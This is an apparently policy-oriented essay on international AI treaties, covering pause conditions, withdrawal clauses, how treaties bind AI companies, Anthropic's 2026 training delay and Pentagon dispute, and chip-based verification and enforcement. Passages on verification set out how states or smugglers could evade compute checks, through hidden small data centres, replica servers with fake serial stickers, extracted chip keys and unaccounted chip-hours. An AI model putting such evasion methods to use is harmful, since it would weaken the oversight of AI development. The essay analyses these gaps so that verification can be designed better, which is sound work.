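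A period without incidents has a similar weakness, so Finke's rating of "medium" for its accuracy seems generous. Only models allowed by the cap would be in use, and their good behaviour would be weak evidence about the more powerful models that would follow. An opponent of relaxation could also cause an incident deliberately. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. Negotiators would have to decide which incidents were serious enough to count, or the condition might never be met.

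Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the deadline, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

The MIRI draft would keep its limits for as long as necessary, possibly for decades. It suggests lifting them only after alignment researchers have spent years solving problems successfully and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. It says a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be long enough.

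### Expiry, review and withdrawal

A limit with an expiry date ends unless the parties agree to keep it, which favours any state that wants it gone, because that state only has to refuse to negotiate. In Finke's plan, a government that regretted joining could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. If the limit instead continued until everyone agreed to lift it, a government that wanted to hold back its rivals could keep it in place after the danger had passed.

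New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement, although neither country's weapons had become less dangerous.

Ending a cap on computation would also cause a sudden jump in capability. Even if algorithms improved only threefold a year, a given amount of computation would be 3⁵ = 243 times as productive by the time a five-year cap ended. Companies could buy chips and prepare their largest training runs for that day. Raising the cap in small steps, with tests after each one, would reduce the jump.

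With periodic review, a limit stays in force while the parties discuss it, so it doesn't end suddenly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined a deadline with periodic review. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. They also review it every five years. The 2015 and 2022 reviews ended without an agreed text, and the treaty stayed in force.

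Article X also lets a member withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice (six, according to Finke's survey) and explain what the events are.

North Korea is the only state to have used the clause. It gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution, it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Many members rejected this argument, and the membership as a whole has never agreed on whether North Korea legally left. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council in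 February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

The notice period gave other governments time to respond, but they did not use it well. It also did not affect the knowledge and materials North Korea had acquired as a member.

For an AI agreement, Finke suggests requiring four months' notice to withdraw. He is mainly worried about a state outside the agreement that starts building a data centre large enough to catch up with the members. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a member that saw the work begin could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

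A short notice period also helps a member that wants to get around the limit legally. It could give notice, gather chips during the four months and start training the day after they end. At the speeds given earlier, 10,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 24 days. The remaining members would therefore have about five months from the notice to change its mind or respond before the run finished.

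The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, discouraged members from leaving. If one gave notice, the treaty would end for all of them two years later, so a state that left would also free its rivals from the limits. Japan still gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A body with the power to halt AI development might keep that power after the danger had passed. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, studied three organisations that took on new powers during a crisis. All three were still using them years later.

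During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the WHO warned travellers away from parts of China and Canada without those countries' consent or the legal authority to do so. Two years later its members added emergency powers to the health regulations, including the director-general's power to declare an emergency. After its 2001 resolution on terrorist financing, the Security Council made further permanent laws for every country in 2004, 2014 and 2017. In the euro crisis, international lenders gained the right to review and potentially veto Greek economic legislation, and they still had it when the source for this example was written.

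Kreuder-Sonnen gives several reasons why emergency powers can be hard to remove. An organisation rarely takes such powers against the wishes of its strongest members, who then benefit from keeping them. Reversing a decision often requires unanimity or a large majority, so a few states can block the reversal. International courts are weak, and each use of a power becomes a precedent for the next. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's earlier article, *WHO decides on the exception*, describes an "emergency trap", in which a body with emergency powers finds it easier and more tempting to treat further problems as emergencies.

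Three cases cannot show how often this happens, and Kreuder-Sonnen says he wanted only to show that it can happen. Some powers may also last because they work. Most governments thought the WHO had handled SARS well, and they approved the new regulations themselves.

Organisations sometimes lose emergency powers too. Besides the changes to the Security Council's blacklists, a backlash after the swine flu pandemic led to restrictions on the WHO. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that opponents succeed when they can convince others that a power does more harm than the emergency justifies. This was easier for the blacklists, which denied named people a fair hearing, than for the Council's laws, which mainly restricted governments. By 2006 the fear of terrorism had also faded.

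On this account, a halt that ruined a particular company might provoke more effective opposition than a general ban on large training runs. But the fear might not fade in the same way, because supporters of a ban could credit it for every year without an incident.

The thirty-day limit on emergency changes in the MIRI draft is sensible because it puts the burden on those who want to keep the restriction. But the article that creates it does not specify whether the head of the technical body could reissue the same change on the thirty-first day. It also lets the technical body pause a training run until it considers the run safe, with no time limit, so a developer could wait indefinitely unless one of the two governments on the council vetoed the order.

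## How would an international rule bind an AI company?

An international body that ordered OpenAI to pause a training run would usually need the American government to enforce the order. Treaties bind states, and most affect companies only through the laws of the countries where those companies operate. A rule meant to override states and companies therefore depends heavily on what governments do after they join the treaty.

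### From treaty to penalty

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to pass criminal laws that prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do. The steps the United States took to do this could be a model for an AI treaty.

| Step | Chemical weapons in the United States | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 | The country joins a ban on unlicensed training above a ceiling |
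| Statute | Congress made breaches a crime in October 1998 | Congress makes unlicensed training a crime |
| Licence or report | Under rules of December 1999, companies report their work with listed chemicals | A regulator licenses each large training run |
| Inspection | International inspectors visit plants with American escorts | Inspectors compare the declared computation with the data centre's records |
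| Penalty | Fines for refusing inspectors, prison for making weapons | Fines, loss of the licence, prison |

The rules for companies came 32 months after the Senate's vote. If the computation needed for a given AI ability fell tenfold a year, the rate given by Epoch AI, it would fall more than 400-fold in that time. Governments would therefore need to have their AI statutes ready before the treaty took effect.

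National courts then decide what the statute covers. US prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the chemical weapons statute for spreading toxic chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's lover. The statute's wording seemed to cover any harmful use of a toxic chemical, but in 2014 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant it to reach a local assault. That was probably sensible, but a developer on trial over a training run would also argue for a narrow reading.

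### Where the chain breaks

Some governments join a treaty but never pass the law needed to apply it at home. In 2004 the International Court of Justice told the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners, because the police had not informed them of their right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that this judgment did not bind Texas, since Congress had passed no law to carry it out. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August, which broke the United States' promise to other states.

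Governments that do legislate may produce very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty jurisdictions regulate the same subjects in similar terms, but by very different legal means. Seventeen define which models they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. If a treaty simply required its members to license dangerous models, a company might need a licence in one country but not in another.

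A company could also move to a country outside the treaty. Article VII of the chemical treaty makes members extend their criminal law to their own nationals abroad, and an AI treaty could make a parent company responsible for its foreign subsidiaries. But the parent could change its nationality, as shipowners do by registering their vessels in Panama or Liberia. Moving a frontier laboratory would be harder than re-registering a ship because it needs specialised staff, a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of chips. Renting a data centre in a country outside the treaty would be easier, since the staff could stay at home and download the finished model.

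Once a developer has published a model for download, withdrawing its licence achieves little, and people who download the model can strip out its safeguards. According to the text on Government.nl, the companies and governments that signed the Paris Declaration acknowledged this danger and wanted to address it without losing the benefits of open models, but they did not say how. A licensing rule would therefore have to apply before publication.

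An international rule binds a company least effectively when the government is its customer, because the officials who should prosecute the company work for the government that wants its product. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an international inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. An AI developer working on a secret military project could expect similar protection.

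### Binding companies directly

A treaty could close some of these gaps by giving companies duties of their own under international law, but states have seldom agreed to this. After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg convicted managers of the chemical company IG Farben, but prosecutors did not charge the company itself. In 1998 the founders of the International Criminal Court rejected a French proposal to let the court try companies. The UN began work on a treaty about business and human rights in 2014, and its drafts still leave it to states to regulate companies.

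International rules usually bind companies through states, but deep-sea mining is an exception. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants minerals from the international seabed signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. A member state must sponsor the company, but the Authority itself can fine it or suspend its contract, and an international tribunal can hear disputes between the two. An AI agency could sign similar contracts with developers, perhaps in return for access to advanced chips.

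A system like the International Seabed Authority's depends on companies being unable to get permission elsewhere. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the American government for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created the Authority, and has its own law on seabed mining, so it could let the company mine without the Authority's approval.

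Governments avoid imposing duties on companies directly under international law, partly because they want to keep control of their own companies. They may also worry that companies with such duties will demand more rights. Many investment treaties already let foreign companies sue a government before arbitrators, as Philip Morris did when Australia and Uruguay restricted cigarette packaging. Philip Morris lost both cases, but an AI company might try the same against a country that shut down its data centre.

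### Closing markets to uncertified countries

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an indirect method in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would examine countries, not companies, and certify those whose laws and regulators met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Scientists who met in Beijing supported a similar idea in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which would make access to global markets depend on national rules that pass an international audit.

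In aviation, a national regulator's failure to meet international standards can already restrict that country's airlines. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating because the Mexican regulator fell short of those standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, however safe an individual airline was. Mexico changed its law and regained its earlier rating in September 2023.

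Suppose a developer in an uncertified country earns $8 billion a year from customers in certified countries, and meeting the standard would cost it $3 billion a year. It would be $5 billion better off if its government joined, so it has a reason to lobby for the treaty. If it earned only $2 billion there, it would rather lose those customers than meet the standard.

A ban would also hurt the certified countries, because their own businesses would lose access to the products. If they excluded the United States, they would lose many of the best models available, and their companies would soon ask for exceptions. The threat of a ban would be more credible if the United States or China were among the certified countries.

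Restricting market access also has no effect on a military project that sells nothing, and Trager and his colleagues intended their scheme for civilian AI. Even for civilian products, enforcement would be uneven. A government can stop a foreign company from selling chatbot subscriptions, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design an imported car.

### What trade law would allow

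World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from treating one member's products worse than another's, and a ban on products from uncertified countries would do that. The rules make exceptions for measures that protect life and health if those measures do not discriminate unfairly.

The closest precedent is a dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban. It accepted that protecting turtles could justify a trade restriction, but objected that the United States had demanded essentially its own programme from every country and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then began to accept other programmes that worked equally well, and in 2001 it won when Malaysia challenged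 the revised ban.

An AI certificate would therefore have a reasonable chance in court if every country could apply for it and the examiners judged results instead of requiring one method. A coalition that copied the EU's AI Act and required everyone else to adopt it would have a weaker case. Members could also plead national security, but that exception was written for arms, nuclear materials and wartime emergencies, so it fits a model capable of dangerous cyberattacks better than an ordinary chatbot.

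A powerful country might respond with tariffs instead of suing, and the coalition would have to decide whether the standard was worth a trade war.

### What developers let themselves change

Leading developers have made some of their own safety commitments conditional and dropped others. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the framework's measures depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic, as described earlier, dropped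 its pledge to pause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would judge whether that was the case, and the public shareholders it has had since its stock market debut in November might disagree.

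Outside evaluators can make such promises easier to check. Anthropic has begun giving evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a problem, but the company decides what to do about it.

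Amodei seems to accept part of this objection, since he now wants legislation to require evaluators at every frontier company. He would also let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. These measures would supply the statute, licence and penalty that his company's policy lacks, at least within the United States.

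### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company did this mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

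The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Its researchers can use the time to improve their methods, so the next model starts later but probably with better methods. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay's effect.

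The two men are measuring different things. Six more weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if it hardly changed when dangerous AI arrived. But the estimate suggests that a rule delaying only the largest training runs would do little to slow progress, which is also why the MIRI draft restricts research.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. He estimates that if the practice continued throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and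 a half to five months. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that developers should stop altogether and that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. But with rivals only a few months behind, Anthropic could lose most of its lead by waiting 90 days unless a law made everyone wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions in comments to Fortune (2026).

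### The lawsuit over slowing down together

Companies that don't want to slow AI development alone could agree to do it together, but American competition law may forbid that. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

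The alleged agreement happened mostly in public. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

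The plaintiffs have to show an agreement. Competitors may legally do the same thing as long as each decides for itself, and four executives praising an idea does not amount to a deal to carry it out. But if the court found an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices replied that such arguments should be made to Congress, and that the engineers could not set competition aside on their own.

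Amodei wrote in his essay that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least make them possible.

A public rule would change the companies' legal position because each would be obeying a law, not an agreement with its rivals. If Congress imposed a 90-day wait, the subscribers could not sue the companies for it. The subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lawyer argues that private agreements between powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

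A treaty alone might not protect the companies from competition claims, because an American court would probably look for a statute carrying it out. A law requiring a 90-day wait would also not cover a private agreement to wait 120 days. Congress could exempt such agreements, as it did in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives companies a defence against competition claims when they follow a voluntary plan that the government has approved.

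### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the American military banned the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Their dispute tested whether a company can limit what its own government does with AI.

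| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused |
| 27 February | President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company |
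| 3 March | Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington ruled for the department in a parallel case |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case |

Hegseth had used two laws, so there were two cases. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The first law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence of that. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the department had it, or see what officers asked it. The limits on use existed only in the contract. Lin also set aside Trump's ban and Hegseth's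 order to contractors, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

The second law, from 2018, defines risk more broadly. The judges in Washington held, two to one, that it covers a supplier that shapes its product to deny the military some uses, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic's training influences how each new version of Claude behaves, even though the company had no secret switch, and the court said the department could not be left with models "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who thought Congress was concerned with deception and sabotage, not with a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

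The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, but the label under the older law does not. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

### Who should decide

The government mainly argues that a company should not choose how the country fights, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, objected to a supplier becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold such a veto.

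Emil Michael, the official who wrote the case for the label, said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department phoned for permission, but a commander in the middle of an attack might reasonably not want to wait for an answer. The Washington court also worried that an overly restricted model might stop working during an important operation.

Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Anthropic knew how its models fail and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough.

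The democratic argument is strong on whether the United States should have autonomous weapons. It is weaker as a reason to punish a company for declining to supply them because, as Judge Lin pointed out, the department could buy from somebody else. Anthropic says the ruling in Washington gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Henderson argued similarly in her dissent that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

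Even if Anthropic wins, its limits will cover only its own models. Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. A company's refusal may delay a dangerous use or draw attention to it, but cannot prevent it while a capable rival is willing to sell.

### What an international rule would have settled

If the United States had joined a treaty banning weapons that attack people without meaningful human control, and Congress had written the ban into statute, such attacks would not have been a "lawful use". The department's own contract clause would therefore have excluded them. The same limit would have bound OpenAI and every other supplier, and elected politicians would have chosen it, which answers the complaint about a private veto.

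A statute would also have helped Anthropic if the government had tried to force it to supply its AI for the forbidden use, as Hegseth had threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. The company could have replied that complying would be a crime, which would have been a much better defence than citing its terms of service.

The treaty would not have ended the argument about reliability. A weapon might satisfy the rule with a better model and still be too dangerous with Claude. The two sides could also have disagreed about which weapons the treaty allowed if it had used wording like the Geneva draft's "context-appropriate" control.

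An international rule would probably have done less about surveillance. A government that watches its own citizens does most of the harm at home, so harm across borders gives other states little reason to interfere. A relevant treaty already exists, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. The United States joined it in 1992, but the Senate declared that the covenant's main articles would not take effect in American courts without further legislation, so Anthropic could not have relied on it there.

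In both cases the president would still have controlled the prosecutors. If he had secretly ordered a forbidden use, the officers who carried it out and the engineers who supplied the model would have been best placed to expose it. Anthropic could not have seen what the department was asking Claude to do.

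## How would a breach be found, and what would happen to a state that refused?

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and foreign governments would know even less. To check whether a state was keeping an AI treaty, they would need evidence that the state could not easily hide. Most proposals would get that evidence from AI chips, because the chips are expensive and large projects need thousands of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would have inspectors confirm that a state's declared uses of its chips are genuine and search for uses it had not declared.

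### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but it has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, partly because it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

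Satellites can find a site with 10,000 H100 chips because it needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 chips) and missed all the smaller ones.

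A site too small to find could still break a strict limit. The table assumes that the chips run at half their top speed.

| Hidden H100 chips | How hard the site is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Looks like an ordinary container | 8 months | 630 years |
| 1,000 | Looks like many commercial buildings | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, unless the owner disguises it | 2 days | 6 years |
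| 100,000 | Difficult to disguise, but perhaps not impossible | 6 hours | 8 months |

Inspectors could police a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP much more confidently than the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴, but the higher limit would stop far fewer projects.

Inspectors can also be fooled on site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who only read the stickers would have found nothing wrong, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works.

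A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could use this method within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates two to four years, but it assumes a more capable opponent, a government that might extract the secret key that identifies a chip. Another chip could then use the key to answer from the approved location.

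### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can do something like an audit. The operator declares every job its chips have run. The inspectors rerun random parts of those jobs on computers they trust, then check whether the declared jobs account for all the chips' working time.

Small gaps matter. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days, and each chip-hour provides about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If inspectors can account for only 90% of the time, the rest could hide

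7.2 million × 10% × 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is more than the MIRI draft's ceiling. Accounting for 95% would be enough for one month but not for two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, suit agreements that can tolerate fairly large errors.

Inspectors could instead limit the speed of the cables between small groups of chips. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer users' questions, so slow connections would hamper a large training run but leave existing models available. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus access to the building. Better methods of training across distant sites could make the limit less effective.

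Workers on a secret project might also report it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 workers, the chance that at least one reports the project that year is 87%, but with 20 it is 18%. A government would also choose loyal workers and might threaten their families. The MIRI draft would make retaliation against whistleblowers a breach of the treaty and require members to offer them and their families asylum or similar protection.

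Staff matter most for checking limits on research, because research may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including methods for finding secret projects.

### What works now

The estimates below come from *Mechanisms to Verify*, except for the last row, which comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Method | Time needed |
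|---|---|
| Chip registers, counting chips on site, satellite images | Less than a year |
| Tamper-proof devices added to existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, about a year to make and fit |
| Location signals that a hostile government cannot fake | 2–4 years |
| New chips with secure built-in checks | At least 2 years, then over a year to replace much of the old stock |
| Built-in meters that count a chip's operations | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to become widespread |

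*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblowing and interviews the methods closest to ready, though it gives no dates. It expects that cheats could get around the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. A treaty that took effect next year would therefore need foreign inspectors inside data centres, which many governments would dislike more than a sealed device.

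### Why training is easier to check than use

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But someone using a finished model to plan an attack might need only one server for an afternoon, and nobody outside the building would notice a difference from ordinary use.

Even a device attached to the chip might not detect a breach. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that whether a use is malicious often depends on what somebody does with the result of a computation. A chip can hardly determine whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

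Other countries could therefore verify a cap on training better than a ban on AI control of nuclear launches, although the cap is a much cruder way to prevent harm.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie examine a device that could do more than collect evidence. A small second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor the chip's work. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the chip would stop working.

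Suppose a government orders a company to train a model with ten times the permitted computation. If the devices only provide evidence, the run goes ahead, and the company must either hand over records of the breach or stop providing records. Other states then decide what to do. If the devices apply an international ruleset, the chips do not carry out the run. The rules override both the government and the company directly, without an inspector, a court or a vote.

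The government could make new chips without the device, but that would take time and others might notice. It could also use the millions of older chips already in service, which have no such device. Each side would also worry that the other had sabotaged the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly examining one device in every thousand. If 1,000 devices had been sabotaged, this would give a 63% chance of catching at least one.

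### Who could change the ruleset

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of major states or blocs holds the signing keys. The chips accept a new ruleset only if every member has signed it, so any member can veto a change. Each version expires after a period such as three months, so that everyone has to install the next one. If the group cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the old version.

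Without that extension, a single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way around the device would have a strong reason to refuse, because its own chips would keep working. But with only three signatories, two could refuse an extension in order to extract concessions from the third.

Voting by a large majority would prevent any single state from vetoing a rule, but it would also let the majority write a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on vetoes for this reason, and suggest that smaller countries could share one. They also propose a permanent guarantee, comparable to a bill of rights, that small computations would be allowed, though this would be difficult to build into early versions.

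They use a simple model of two rival states to ask whether either would break such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state gains by breaking the agreement if

*W* × *q* × (1 − *p*) > 1

where *q* is the chance that the first state to break it wins the race, and *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the first to cheat has a 75% chance of winning, a perceived risk of catastrophe above about 11% is enough to keep both states in. If winning is worth 3, the risk has to exceed 56%. A president who considers the danger a hoax would put *p* at zero and break the agreement in either case.

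Fast detection helps by reducing the cheat's head start. If *q* falls to 50%, a state that values winning at 1.5 has no reason to cheat even if it sees no danger. Aarne and Petrie think evidence-only devices may make a more stable agreement, because the other side can resume training as soon as it detects a breach. Under a ruleset, the other side's chips might remain locked while the cheat pulled ahead.

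### From a public finding to force

Most research on verification barely covers what happens after inspectors find a breach, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their own paper doesn't address it. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would give a state accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If it also refused an inspection, others could treat the refusal as evidence of guilt, as they do with nuclear inspections.

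The mildest response is to publish the finding, which mainly hurts a government that cares about its reputation or needs foreign investors. Members could then withdraw shared benefits, such as access to their AI models and rented chips.

Export limits would stop the state from buying more chips. Under the MIRI draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to any country outside the treaty, even one that had done nothing wrong. Chips last only a few years, so a country that could not replace them would gradually lose computing capacity. Economic sanctions would also put pressure on the rest of the state's economy, including people who had nothing to do with AI.

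As a last resort, Article XII of the MIRI draft allows "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or imminently intends to. Members could sabotage its AI projects through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency it must follow milder measures. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to annex territory or change a regime. Other members agree not to retaliate.

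One member could attack without asking the others first, because the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. Even then, the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The draft's presumption about unauthorised training also means that even an oversized weather model could meet part of the test for an attack, although bombing it would almost certainly be disproportionate.

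A country outside the treaty would not have agreed to any of this. The draft bases these attacks on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many lawyers would regard bombing a data centre as aggression. The country might respond with war, in which case the enforcement clause could cause the kind of conflict the treaty was partly meant to prevent.

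The drafters reply that states will act against a threat to their survival whether or not a treaty says so. They think that stating the threat of force openly deters better and lets the treaty limit when and how states use force. They also think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous than the agreement.

The first part of this reply is persuasive about governments that already believe superintelligence could kill everyone. But a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated may see the clause as an excuse to attack it, and so hide its chips more carefully. Deterrence also requires the target to believe it will be safe if it complies.

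### A small state that refuses

Suppose a small country with 5,000 H100 chips and no chip industry expels its inspectors. It could exceed the MIRI ceiling in about five days, long before sanctions had any effect. But dozens of models had already passed that ceiling by 2025, and one more would not be a catastrophe. The same chips would need about 15 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give export limits and sanctions some time to work, though better algorithms would leave them less.

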